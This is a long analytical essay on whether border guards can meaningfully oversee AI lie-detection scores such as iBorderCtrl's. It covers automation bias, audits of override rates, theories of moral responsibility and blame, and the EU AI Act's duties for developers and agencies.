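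The low correction rate is more troubling because the profiles were flawed. The ministry had adjusted the formula to put 20 per cent of people in the first profile, 60 in the second and 20 in the third, without any statistical analysis of their needs. It later changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent, and estimated that this would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed. People could get a different profile even if nothing in their lives had changed.

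Some caseworkers disagreed less openly, by entering answers they knew would produce the profile they wanted. In *Profiling the unemployed*, Niklas describes some clerks who treated the computer's result as final, others who treated it as one part of a wider assessment, and others who adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person. A border guard would find it harder to work around a deception score in this way, because the data come from the traveller's own webcam.

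A border guard would also be short of time. If 10,000 travellers include 100 liars, a tool that correctly classifies 75 per cent of each group flags 2,550 people. Reviewing each flag for ten minutes would take 425 hours. iBorderCtrl's partners wanted to shorten queues, so an agency that gave its guards enough time to question the score would lose some of the benefit it had bought the system for. Chatham House distinguishes an official's legal authority to reject a result from the authority he has in practice, and a guard with a long queue may have only the legal authority.

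### Travellers whom nobody checks

Even a perfect review of flags would miss the 25 liars whom the tool clears among those 10,000 travellers.

Many systems are designed to send officials only the cases they flag. In 2019, the automated comparison of booking data produced no match for 99.41 per cent of passengers, and nobody examined their data further. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, the system automatically approves anyone who produces no hit, and officials see only the rest. Palmiotto notes that Norway's immigration directorate treats applications for citizenship and family residence similarly. iBorderCtrl would also have let low-risk travellers cross after an automatic check.

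There is a reasonable case for having people review only the refusals. An automatic approval spares an honest applicant a delay, while a wrongful refusal can do serious harm. But no guard then checks smugglers who score well. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues more generally that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are, though its experiment did not test reviewers.

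Kalantzi, in *Criminalisation at European Borders and the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, also worries that screening through ETIAS will encourage officials to rely too much on its results. The Polish experience makes this plausible, but Kalantzi offers no data on it.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

Human oversight means that a person can understand, check and reject a system's output. Green surveyed 41 policies that require some form of this for government algorithms, and argues that people mostly cannot do the job the policies give them. Green also argues that, by assuming people can do it, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools. An agency can answer complaints about a tool by pointing to the official who has the final say, and it can blame that official when something goes wrong.

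Green argues that telling officials to override the tool more often would not solve this. An override helps only when the official is right and the tool is wrong, and people are poor at recognising those cases. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification before the agency could adopt the tool.

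The passenger data and the Allegheny study count against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. In both, officials seem to have rejected bad outputs far more readily than good ones, or at least to have rejected a great many outputs. But they had records to consult, which are often missing for deception scores, so Green's argument is stronger for these scores than for algorithms in general. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* notes that the EU's highest court required clear, objective criteria for reviewing passenger matches. An official checking for a mistaken identity can easily compare dates of birth, but it is hard to imagine a similar criterion for a suspicious facial movement.

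A second reply, *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025), argues that research has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. It identifies policy, organisational, professional and technological factors that shaped oversight in Polish job centres. If clerks agreed with the computer partly because disagreeing took more work, a ministry could require them to give reasons in either case. The study makes Green's pessimism about people look too general, but it supports his complaint about policies, since giving the clerks the final word had achieved very little alone.

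Zerilli and colleagues object to human oversight for almost the opposite reason. They argue that when a system is substantially better than people at a task, agencies should prevent people from interfering with it, because interference makes the results worse. By that reasoning, the judges in Kleinberg and Verschuere's study should have accepted the lie detector's results, since it was more accurate than they were. But that tool would flag about 40 per cent of truthful travellers. A border agency couldn't treat all of them as liars, so someone would still have to decide which flagged travellers were lying.

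Green's claim that oversight rules legitimise bad tools is harder to test. The Home Office's defence of visa streaming fits it well, as does the court's acceptance of passenger screening with a high error rate. Yet governments abandoned visa streaming and the Polish profiling system after campaigners challenged them, even though both had a human decision-maker. Each tool had been in use for about five years by then. Nobody knows whether either government would have acted sooner, or never bought the tool, if it could not have cited the officials' role as a safeguard.

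### Procedures that might reduce over-reliance

An agency could require the guard to record his own judgement before he sees the score. Flags that came after the clip had much less influence on Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's viewers. The agency could also use the record to compare the guard's judgements before and after he sees the score and check whether the score improved them.

This is probably the best supported of the available procedures, although nobody has tested it with border guards. One drawback is that the guard has to talk to each traveller before he learns which ones the software flags as suspicious. A guard who has already made a judgement may also ignore a score that should change his mind. Zerilli and colleagues report that designs that force people to think can reduce over-reliance, but that people tend to like them less.

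Some evidence also supports displaying error rates. Zerilli and colleagues cite simulated trials in which warnings about the low accuracy of criminal risk tools appeared to counteract some of the bias in judges' decisions. Disclosing an AI adviser's accuracy also helped Bhattacharya's participants, but the word "Verify" made no difference to Skitka's students. Specific figures may work better than general warnings, although these experiments differ too much to prove it.

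A guard who is told that the tool is "75 per cent accurate" may think that a flagged traveller is probably lying. A statement such as "about 3 in 100 people flagged at this crossing are lying" is much harder to misread, but to display it truthfully the agency would have to know what share of travellers lie at that crossing and how often the tool errs there.

Border agencies could also insert test cases with known answers. For example, a colleague could pose as a traveller with a green result and a passport stamp that contradicts his story. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends training with cases in which the system is known to be wrong, but as a design principle, not a trial result. Training did not help Skitka's students notice events their aid failed to flag. Live tests might work better, because guards would know that any green result could be a test.

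Such tests can show whether a guard still reads passports, but they are less useful for measuring whether he can recognise a lie that leaves no trace in the documents. A few tests also prove little about one guard, because someone who notices 70 per cent of planted errors will pass five tests in a row about 17 per cent of the time.

Random checks on cleared travellers are the only one of these procedures that deals directly with wrong clearances, but inspectors would have to examine many people to find one liar. In the example with 10,000 travellers, 25 of the 7,450 people cleared are lying, or about one in 300. If inspectors examined 300 cleared travellers at random and recognised every liar among them, they would have a 37 per cent chance of finding none. They would need to examine about 890 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, and more than twice as many if their checks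 exposed only four liars in ten.

The checks would be more useful if the agency drew the sample from all travellers and hid the score from the inspectors. It could then estimate the base rate and both error rates without the score influencing the inspectors' findings. Even so, inspectors would miss some lies that leave no evidence, and the agency would have to search hundreds of honest people just to produce the statistics.

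Stricter rules can also reduce how often officials use a tool. Detroit's police now run 91 per cent fewer facial recognition searches than in 2023, after three misidentifications and wrongful arrests, a 2024 settlement and new policies, according to OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Fewer searches mean fewer chances of a wrongful arrest, but the figure doesn't show whether officers check the remaining matches more carefully.

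### What an override rate can show

Agencies can easily audit how often officials override the computer's advice, because the computer already records each override, but it is hard to say what a good override rate would be.

Suppose four guards each receive 100 flags from the tool that is 75 per cent accurate. Petra, Jonas and Karl work at an ordinary crossing where 1 per cent of travellers lie, so about 3 of each guard's 100 flagged travellers are lying. Eva sees only people whose documents already put the chance of a lie at 75 per cent. If the flag is independent of the documents, it raises that chance to 90 per cent, so about 90 of her 100 are lying.

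| Guard | Liars among 100 flagged | Flags overridden | Truthful people released | Liars released | Truthful people still held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 3 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 7 |
| Jonas | 3 | 90 | 87 | 3 | 10 |
| Eva | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Karl | 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 87 |

Petra and Jonas both override 90 per cent of flags. Petra releases most of the honest travellers and holds all three liars, while Jonas releases every liar and holds ten honest travellers. Eva and Karl both override 10 per cent. Eva makes no mistakes, and Karl holds 87 honest travellers.

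A manager who set a minimum override rate of 50 per cent would praise Jonas and reprimand Eva. Guards might also release people at random to reach the target. A maximum rate would do the reverse, and make guards like Petra hold honest travellers more often.

The Polish correction rate of under 4 per cent therefore does not prove that the clerks had automation bias. The stronger evidence is that many distrusted the profiles, had little time to review them and sometimes changed the answers instead of the result. Nor does the 81 per cent rejection rate for passenger matches prove that the reviewers chose well. To judge either group, an auditor would need to know the true facts about a random sample of people in each category, including those the officials released.

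## When a guard is morally responsible for a wrong decision

An auditor who knew which travellers had lied could tell which guards had made mistakes, but would still have to work out which guards deserved blame. Suppose the deception tool gives a red result for a truthful student, a guard then refuses her entry, and she loses her place on a summer course. People who ask whether the guard is "responsible" may mean any of four things.

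### Causing harm, deserving blame, answering for it and repairing it

The guard caused the student's loss if it would not have happened without his decision. By the same test, the developer who set the threshold and the driver of the bus that brought her to the border also caused it. Nobody would blame the driver, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* distinguishes causing a harm from deserving blame for it. The guard deserves blame only if he also lacked a good excuse.

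Someone may have to answer for the refusal without being at fault. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, the political theorist Thompson (2014) distinguishes contributing to an outcome from having to explain it or face sanctions for it. A head of the border post who was on leave that day may still owe the student an explanation.

An agency can owe repair without anyone being at fault. It might owe the student the price of her course even if none of its staff did anything wrong. *The Problem of Many Hands* (Thompson, 2004) notes that one official can be more at fault than another without owing a larger share of the compensation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes arrangements, first set out by the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a whole group is liable for what one member did.

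In ordinary speech, people don't clearly separate causing a harm from being to blame for it. *Culpable Causation*, a psychology paper, argues that people asked for the main cause of a harm tend to name the one for which somebody is most to blame. Someone who says that a guard's mistake "caused" a refusal may therefore be making a judgement about blame without arguing for it.

### The argument that the guard decided

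An agency that wants to blame the guard has a simple argument:

1. The guard made the decision.
2. The guard could have decided otherwise.
3. The guard knew, or should have known, that the score was weak evidence.
4. Therefore the guard is to blame for the wrong decision.

The conclusion follows only if "wrong" means that the evidence did not justify the decision, not just that it turned out badly. Anna satisfied all three premises when she referred a truthful traveller, but she did nothing blameworthy, because she had found a discrepancy in a visa and given the red result its proper weight.

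The usual objection to the first premise is that other people made much of the decision before the guard saw the traveller, by choosing the questions, the threshold and the colour on the screen. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, suggests describing the outcome more narrowly in such cases. Here, the guard decided to refuse the student without ringing the course organisers, though he did not decide that she would score above the threshold.

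A guard might also say that any other guard would have done the same. Thompson argues that if this defence excused one official, it would excuse all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. This argument doesn't apply when iBorderCtrl lets a low-risk traveller cross automatically, because no guard has made a decision.

As for the second premise, Thompson thinks officials who say they had no choice usually mean somebody else limited their options. He compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses, and people should judge him by the options he had. A guard under orders to refer every flagged traveller has very few options, but he can write "red result, no other grounds" in the file instead of "suspicious answers".

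*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how limiting people's options affects how responsible they feel. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, and software offered each person six, four, two or only one of the possible actions. People offered one action felt less responsible for a crash than the other groups did, while people offered two felt about as responsible as those offered six. Everyone could also reject all the actions on offer, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

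Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, which make people feel responsible without giving them any real ability to prevent harm. If a guard loses his promotion for using his right to override, that right is close to a pseudo-choice. However, their experiment measures only what people feel, and those feelings can be wrong. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash, so people who felt responsible for the crash were blaming themselves for something they could not have prevented.

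The third premise is the weakest. The Hungarian policeman who saw a score of 48 was given no error rate, so he can't have known how unreliable the score was. Whether he should have known depends on what he could have found out. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and he thinks it is no excuse if the official should have expected mistakes of that kind.

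A 2025 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog uses the philosopher Torsten Wilholt's distinction between things we know we don't know and things we cannot yet imagine. Only the second kind of ignorance is a good excuse. A guard given an unexplained score knows that he doesn't know how accurate it is, so he has reason to be cautious before refusing anyone. But if his managers told him only that the tool was "75 per cent accurate", a figure that is easy to misread, they would deserve more of the blame than he would.

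The agency was better placed than the guard to find out how accurate the tool was. Minkin and Brandner argue that an agency is justified in using such a tool only if it is more accurate than human experts. This seems too strict, because a less accurate tool can still improve a guard's decisions if its mistakes are unrelated to the guard's. Even under a looser standard, the agency would have to know how accurate the tool was at its own crossings before giving it to guards.

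The argument therefore holds for some guards, such as one who had time and authority but refused a traveller whose confirmed hotel booking was in front of him. It doesn't show that having the final word is enough to make a guard blameworthy.

### The responsibility gap

If the guard has an excuse, there may be nobody to blame for the wrong decision, Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004).

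Matthias begins with ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what a machine will do, and people who use the machine as described accept responsibility for the result. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. In each case, whoever is responsible could have predicted and controlled what happened.

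This arrangement does not work for machines that learn. Nobody can work out a neural network's rules from its weights. If the network keeps learning in use, its behaviour also depends on what it encounters. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then foresee a particular error, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame either. He also thinks society cannot do without such machines, so there will be more and more harms for which nobody is responsible.

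Having a guard check every result doesn't by itself close the responsibility gap. Matthias considers this kind of check for a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images. He objects that the program exists for places that have no expert, and that nobody would need it if every machine came with one. This objection doesn't apply at a border crossing, where a guard is already present. But Matthias also holds that people cannot supervise a machine that has more information than they do, and a guard cannot check how iBorderCtrl reached its score.

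The responsibility gap is still much smaller for deception scores than for Matthias's examples. iBorderCtrl's network learned from recorded volunteers before anyone took it to a crossing, so its developers could estimate its error rate in advance. An agency that knows the error rate can predict roughly how many truthful travellers the tool will flag, and it decides what will happen to them. Matthias rejects statistics as an answer, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work well does not rule out a particular failure. He is right about that, and perhaps nobody could have predicted that this student would get a red result. But the agency can deserve blame for how it decided to treat flagged travellers.

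Matthias's claim that we need learning machines is also weak here, because border guards have always checked travellers without deception scores. An agency that introduces the scores does so by choice, whereas controlling sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building may well require a machine that learns.

### The moral crumple zone

People usually blame someone for a serious failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

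Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

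Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but American news coverage focused on the pilots.

Elish points out that regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. If a border agency defines a deception score as mere advice, every wrong decision is likewise the guard's by definition. This can happen without anyone planning it, which is why Elish thinks "moral crumple zone" means more than "scapegoat".

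Not every failure produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame went to its manufacturer. The operators could not see the fault, and months of inquiry had already implicated the software by the time the accidents became public. If Elish is right about the pattern, a guard is most likely to be blamed when he releases a flagged traveller who then commits a widely reported crime, because the red result will be on file the same day. He is less likely to be blamed for wrongly sending a student to secondary inspection for an afternoon, since that is unlikely to make the news.

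Elish's examples are a few famous accidents, so they don't show how common the pattern is. We also can't use the idea to decide how much blame an operator deserves. Elish accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover, and their faults still count even though other people were also at fault. We need to know how much control a guard had before we can call him a moral crumple zone.

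### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, offers a way to work that out. Many officials contribute to a government decision in many ways, so it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Thompson calls this the problem of many hands. A programmer, the manager who accepted the threshold, the official who bought the tool, whoever trained the guards and a parliament that approved it all might have contributed to the decision to refuse the student.

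People usually blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. Thompson thinks both approaches distort responsibility because they ignore what each person did. He prefers to ask whether each individual's act or omission contributed to the outcome, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately avoided blaming individuals. Thompson complains that its report uses phrases such as "information was not shared" without identifying who failed to share it or whose job needed to change. A border agency that blamed "a system error" for the student's refusal would leave out the same information.

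Thompson admits that even after each person has taken the blame for their own part, the harm may be far greater than all their faults together. He therefore wants organisations to appoint particular people to monitor how they work and correct faults in the design, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they don't. For a deception-detection tool, this could be a named officer who must measure its error rates and can withdraw it. This would not help travellers the tool has already harmed. Thompson also concedes that such overseers need both inside knowledge and independence, but become less independent the more they depend on colleagues for information.

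### Does a predictable bias excuse the guard?

Thompson expects competent officials to anticipate common kinds of mistake, and automation bias is one. It affects even trained specialists. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists looking for lung cancer on chest X-rays missed 2.7 per cent of abnormal cases without AI, but between 20.7 and 33 per cent when an AI system wrongly reported that nothing was there. Their false alarms also rose, from 51.4 per cent of normal cases without AI to more than 80 per cent when the system wrongly reported an abnormality.

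The radiologists still caught at least two thirds of the abnormal cases that the system missed, so the bias did not make the mistake unavoidable. A guard may therefore be to blame for a similar error, though this seems harsh when so many trained people make it. Blaming the guard does not necessarily reduce anyone else's blame. Tiredness also makes lorry drivers predictably dangerous, and we may blame both a driver who carries on when he can barely stay awake and the employer who scheduled a sixteen-hour shift.

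The predictability of automation bias is a stronger reason to blame the people who designed the task than to blame the guard. A guard sees one traveller at a time and may never notice his own bias, but his agency has records of thousands of decisions and could measure it. If the agency finds that guards correct only one wrong flag in five, it can't blame the guards alone for the other four.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) adds that software design, which the developer controls, is only one cause of the bias. There are also individual, motivational and organisational causes, which the body using the software controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people have to account for their decisions. A guard has a substantial excuse if he sees only a red light before he meets the traveller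 and has thirty seconds to decide, but very little if he has ten minutes, good training and the error rate on his screen.

### Four cases

How blame should be divided depends on the facts of the case. Suppose that 1 per cent of travellers are lying, and that the tool correctly classifies 75 per cent of liars and 75 per cent of truthful people. The developer has reported this accuracy honestly. The guard sees a colour but no error rate, has about five minutes to decide and may override the result. His supervisor passes on instructions but never asks how the referrals turn out. The legislators approved the tool because a human makes the final decision, and they did not require a trial at a real crossing.

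- In the first case, a wrong flag followed, a truthful student with valid papers gets a red result. The guard refers her, and she spends four hours in secondary inspection, as the agency's procedure requires.
- In the second, a wrong clearance followed, a man who once overstayed a visa denies it and gets a green result. The guard waves him through without reading the stamps that contradict him.
- In the third, a correct flag overridden, a smuggler gets a red result. The guard checks his papers, hears a plausible story and releases him.
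- In the fourth, a correct clearance overridden, a truthful tourist gets a green result, but the guard detains her because he distrusts people of her nationality.

According to an earlier post on the Blog of the APA (2023), exact percentages of blame are probably hard to justify, so the table describes blame in words. It covers only the officials and the developer. In the second and third cases, the traveller who lied is more to blame than any of them.

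| Case | Guard | Supervisor | Agency | Developer | Legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong flag followed | Little | Some | Most | Little | Some |
| Wrong clearance followed | Much | Some | Much | Little | Little |
| Correct flag overridden | None | None | Little | None | None |
| Correct clearance overridden | Most | Some | Little | None | None |

The agency is mainly to blame for the student's four-hour delay, because it required a long inspection after a result that still leaves a 97 per cent chance that she is truthful. It would deserve much less blame if it had tested the tool at the crossing and limited the extra check to a few minutes. The guard would deserve the most blame if he had refused her entry on the red result alone, and almost none if he had been ordered to refer every traveller the tool flagged. The developer would be much more to blame if it had advertised the 97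 per cent accuracy from tests on faces the tool had already processed instead of the 75 per cent on new people. The supervisor is at fault for not noticing that nearly all the referrals found nothing. The legislators relied on the guard as a safeguard without evidence that he could be one. They would bear no blame if they had required a proper trial and the agency had concealed the results.

The guard who ignored the passport stamps neglected a check he could easily have made. He would be less to blame, and the agency more, if his instructions said that green travellers needed no document check. He would also be less to blame if his supervisor allowed him only thirty seconds for each traveller. The developer would deserve more blame if it had claimed that the tool hardly ever missed a liar, and so would the legislators if they had abolished checks on cleared travellers. If no document could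 have exposed the lie, the guard did nothing wrong, and perhaps nobody did. Something like Matthias's responsibility gap remains in that case, though the agency would still have to defend its decision to accept the tool's rate of missed liars.

Releasing the smuggler was reasonable, since the guard had looked for other evidence and, on the flag alone, the man was very probably honest. The judgement would change if the guard had already found a discrepancy in the papers, as Anna did, because the flag would then have made a lie likely. It would change completely if the guard had taken a bribe. A supervisor who discouraged bag searches to shorten the queue would share the blame, as would legislators who had banned a search that would have found the goods. The agency bears a little of the blame because it showed its guards a colour but not the score. Some of that blame would pass to the developer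 if it had refused to supply the score.

The tool has almost nothing to do with the tourist's treatment, and the guard's prejudice is his own fault. If he had found a real inconsistency in her documents, he would deserve no blame for questioning her, because the tool's clearance is too weak to settle such a doubt. The supervisor and agency would deserve more of the blame if the records showed that he had repeatedly detained people of one nationality and nobody had acted. The developer would deserve some blame only if it had encouraged guards, without evidence, to treat green results as unreliable for that group. Legislators would share the blame if they had exempted guards from giving reasons.

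The agency should answer to the student and the tourist no matter who was at fault, because neither can see how the decision was made. It may also owe them a remedy. The overstayer and the smuggler have no such claim, but the agency may have to explain to the public how they got through.

### Whom observers blame

Observers may divide blame differently. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (2024), asked 2,765 Americans about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then killed a pedestrian. In some versions an algorithm had recommended probation and the judge agreed, and in others it had recommended prison and the judge disagreed.

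People blamed a judge more when he had agreed with the algorithm (by about 9 per cent of the scale) or disagreed with it (by about 6 per cent) than when he had decided alone. They also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result. The effects were small and did not reappear in a second experiment. In that experiment, people who trusted experts more tended to blame a judge more for rejecting the algorithm, while people who thought the judge had stopped using his own judgement blamed him more for agreeing with it.

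The judge who agreed is like a guard who follows a wrong clearance, and the judge who disagreed is like one who overrides a correct flag. Nobody in the experiment went to prison wrongly, so it can't show how people would judge a guard who followed a wrong flag.

Medical experiments are less reassuring for people who override AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and whose patient then came to harm. When the advice was to give standard treatment, participants judged the doctor less liable for accepting it than for rejecting it. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on the same question for countries where court-appointed experts, not lay jurors, determine liability.

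Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment closer to the case of a guard who overrides a correct flag. An AI system flagged a brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. Nearly 75 per cent of mock jurors thought the radiologist had failed in his duty if he had read the scan only after seeing the flag. The figure fell to 53 per cent if he had also read it beforehand. A guard who recorded his own judgement before seeing the flag might get similar protection, although most jurors still found against the radiologist who read the scan twice. In earlier work by the same team, telling jurors the system's error rate also made them more lenient.

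These results may differ from Ozer and colleagues' because the questions differed. Mock jurors had to decide whether a doctor had met a professional duty, and ignoring a correct warning looks like a breach of one. But people expect a judge to use his own judgement. A border guard's job partly resembles both, and nobody seems to have run the experiment with a guard.

It is also uncertain whether a machine takes blame away from the person it advises. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that when someone followed advice to be generous, observers placed slightly more responsibility on a human adviser than on an AI (37.5 against 35, on a scale where 50 meant an equal split). Observers did not punish selfish decisions less when the advice came from a person. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites a laboratory study suggesting the opposite, that people can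 shift blame more easily when they delegate a task to a machine than to another person. Both findings could be true, because delegating a task is different from taking advice on it.

### Following a flag without believing it

A guard's behaviour depends on the blame he expects, even if he is wrong to expect it. Harry Surden, a legal scholar quoted by Ozer and colleagues, argues that a judge is safer adopting a high risk score than releasing someone against it, because the score is in the record if anything goes wrong. Ozer and colleagues also describe Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where a lenient recommendation made judges about 50 per cent more likely to be lenient in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the judges expected some of the blame to fall on the recommendation. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21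 of 65 radiologists said they worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI.

Tamás, the guard who thinks the red result is nonsense but refers the traveller anyway, may be making a similar calculation. He can work out the blame he should expect from each choice:

expected blame = chance that the choice is wrong × chance that the mistake comes to light × blame if it does

Suppose the guard accepts that a flagged traveller has a 3 per cent chance of lying. If he releases a liar, there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody finds out, and he would then get 100 units of blame. If he refers a truthful traveller, there is a 2 per cent chance that a complaint succeeds, and he would then get 10 units of blame. All of these figures except the 3 per cent are invented.

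Releasing the traveller: 0.03 × 0.20 × 100 = 0.60

Referring the traveller: 0.97 × 0.02 × 10 = 0.19

Tamás is 97 per cent sure the traveller is honest, but he refers her because the expected blame for doing so is less than a third of that for letting her through. He doesn't count the hours she loses.

The same incentive can make the guard follow a green result he doubts. For example, he might think two travellers are each 5 per cent likely to be lying, although one has a red result and the other a green one. If he releases a liar after a green result, he can point to the screen, so he might get only 10 units of blame instead of 100. Releasing the traveller with the green result then carries an expected blame of 0.10, compared with 0.19 for referring her. For the traveller with the red result, the expected blame is 1.00 for releasing and 0.19 for referring. He therefore releases the traveller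 with the green result and refers the other, although he thinks both are equally likely to be lying.

His supervisor could change this without changing the tool. If she cut the blame for a reasonable override that turned out badly from 100 units to 25, releasing the first flagged traveller would carry an expected blame of 0.15, slightly less than referring the traveller. If she reviewed referrals closely enough to catch one in ten wrong referrals, the expected blame for referral would rise to 0.97, and releasing the traveller would again carry less expected blame.

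Tamás cannot excuse himself by saying he didn't know better, because he knows that the traveller is probably honest and makes her wait to protect himself. The wrong is small if she loses five minutes but serious if she is turned away. But a supervisor who punishes every override that ends badly makes it risky for him to act on his honest judgment, and that supervisor shares the blame for each referral he makes without thinking it is justified.

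## Legal duties of guards, agencies and developers

The law determines how much of this an agency must do and how much it may leave to a supervisor's discretion. In the European Union the main statute is the AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. Nearly all its duties for a deception tool fall on the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. These will normally be the developer and the border agency, though an agency that commissions a tool and runs it under its own name can be both.

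### High-risk, but not banned

The Act bans the use of software to infer people's emotions, but only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban restricts a border agency's use of such software on its own guards at work, but doesn't stop those guards from using it on travellers.

The Act lists polygraphs and similar tools for migration, asylum and border control separately, as high-risk systems, which are lawful if the developer and the agency meet certain requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give an example very close to the cases discussed so far. Airport guards interview a traveller in secondary inspection while software analyses her words and behaviour and gives them a "supplementary credibility indicator". Another example is a consulate that analyses visa applicants'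 voices.

The classification depends on the system's purpose, so calling the indicator supplementary makes no difference. Under the draft, adding a human cannot change that purpose. Automation bias is also a reason the draft gives for the strict classification, since a score may strongly influence a decision that a person formally makes. The Home Office's defence of visa streaming, that the tool did not decide applications, would not affect the classification.

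A developer can sometimes exempt a listed system by its own assessment, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier objected in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the conditions for this exemption ignore automation bias, because software meant only to support a decision can end up determining it. The draft guidelines largely meet this objection for deception scores by denying the exemption to credibility indicators, which directly influence how an officer examines someone. Software that only transcribes or translates the interview is not high-risk on this ground, as long as its output implies nothing about lying. A developer also can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. The draft treats components that jointly influence a decision about a person as one system, so iBorderCtrl's face analysis and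 its risk assessment tool would be assessed together.

Some uses of the same technology may still be illegal. According to the draft, a tool that predicts "criminal intent" from a person's gaze or speech may fall under the Act's ban on predicting whether individuals will commit crimes. A general trustworthiness score that follows migrants over time and across settings may count as banned social scoring. Whether a developer can lawfully sell much the same measurements could therefore depend on whether the product is sold to detect lies or to predict who will become a smuggler.

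The Act lists border systems as high-risk only in so far as other EU or national law allows their use, so an agency still needs a legal basis outside the Act. iBorderCtrl's partners seem to have understood this when they proposed approaching politicians about legal reforms.

The guidelines are not law and may change. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide from a compliance company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. None seems to have appeared by early December. The final guidelines could drop an example, but they could not remove lie detectors from the list of high-risk systems, because that list is in the Act itself.

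### What the developer must build

The developer's main duty towards the guard is in Article 14, on human oversight. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
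- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output in any particular case
- stop the system.

iBorderCtrl's tablet, which showed the Hungarian policeman an unexplained 48, would hardly have helped him understand the system or interpret its output. But a developer acting alone could not have put this right, because only the agency is in a position to find out how many people lie at its crossing. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the developer's technical documentation has to include the expected accuracy, overall and for particular groups. For iBorderCtrl, that figure would have come from 32 volunteers with suitcases.

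Article 14 also has a stronger safeguard, which requires two competent people to confirm a result separately before anyone acts on it. This applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, and national or EU law can waive it at borders. The draft guidelines state that deception tools do not identify anyone, so the two-person rule doesn't cover them. It is uncertain how much protection travellers lose as a result. In Skitka's simulator, pairs made as many errors as people working alone, but the pairs sat together, whereas the Act requires separate checks. A second guard who hadn't seen the score might well catch more errors than one who had.

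The kind of signal a tool uses affects who checks its compliance. If a border tool also counts as biometric, for instance because it recognises emotions from the face, the draft requires an outside body to assess it. If it falls only into the border category, the developer assesses it. The developer would probably also assess a tool that scored only the wording of answers, even if it were no more accurate than a biometric one.

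### What the agency must do

The agency's duties begin before the first traveller sits down. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must describe:

- how, when and how often the agency will use the system
- which groups it is likely to affect, and what harm they might suffer
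- how people will oversee it
- what the agency will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The agency then sends the results to the national authority that supervises AI products. Article 27 doesn't require the authority's approval, and it sets no level of harm at which the agency must abandon the plan. Article 27 alone would not stop an agency from recording that the tool will flag 2,475 truthful travellers in every 10,000, notifying the authority and going ahead.

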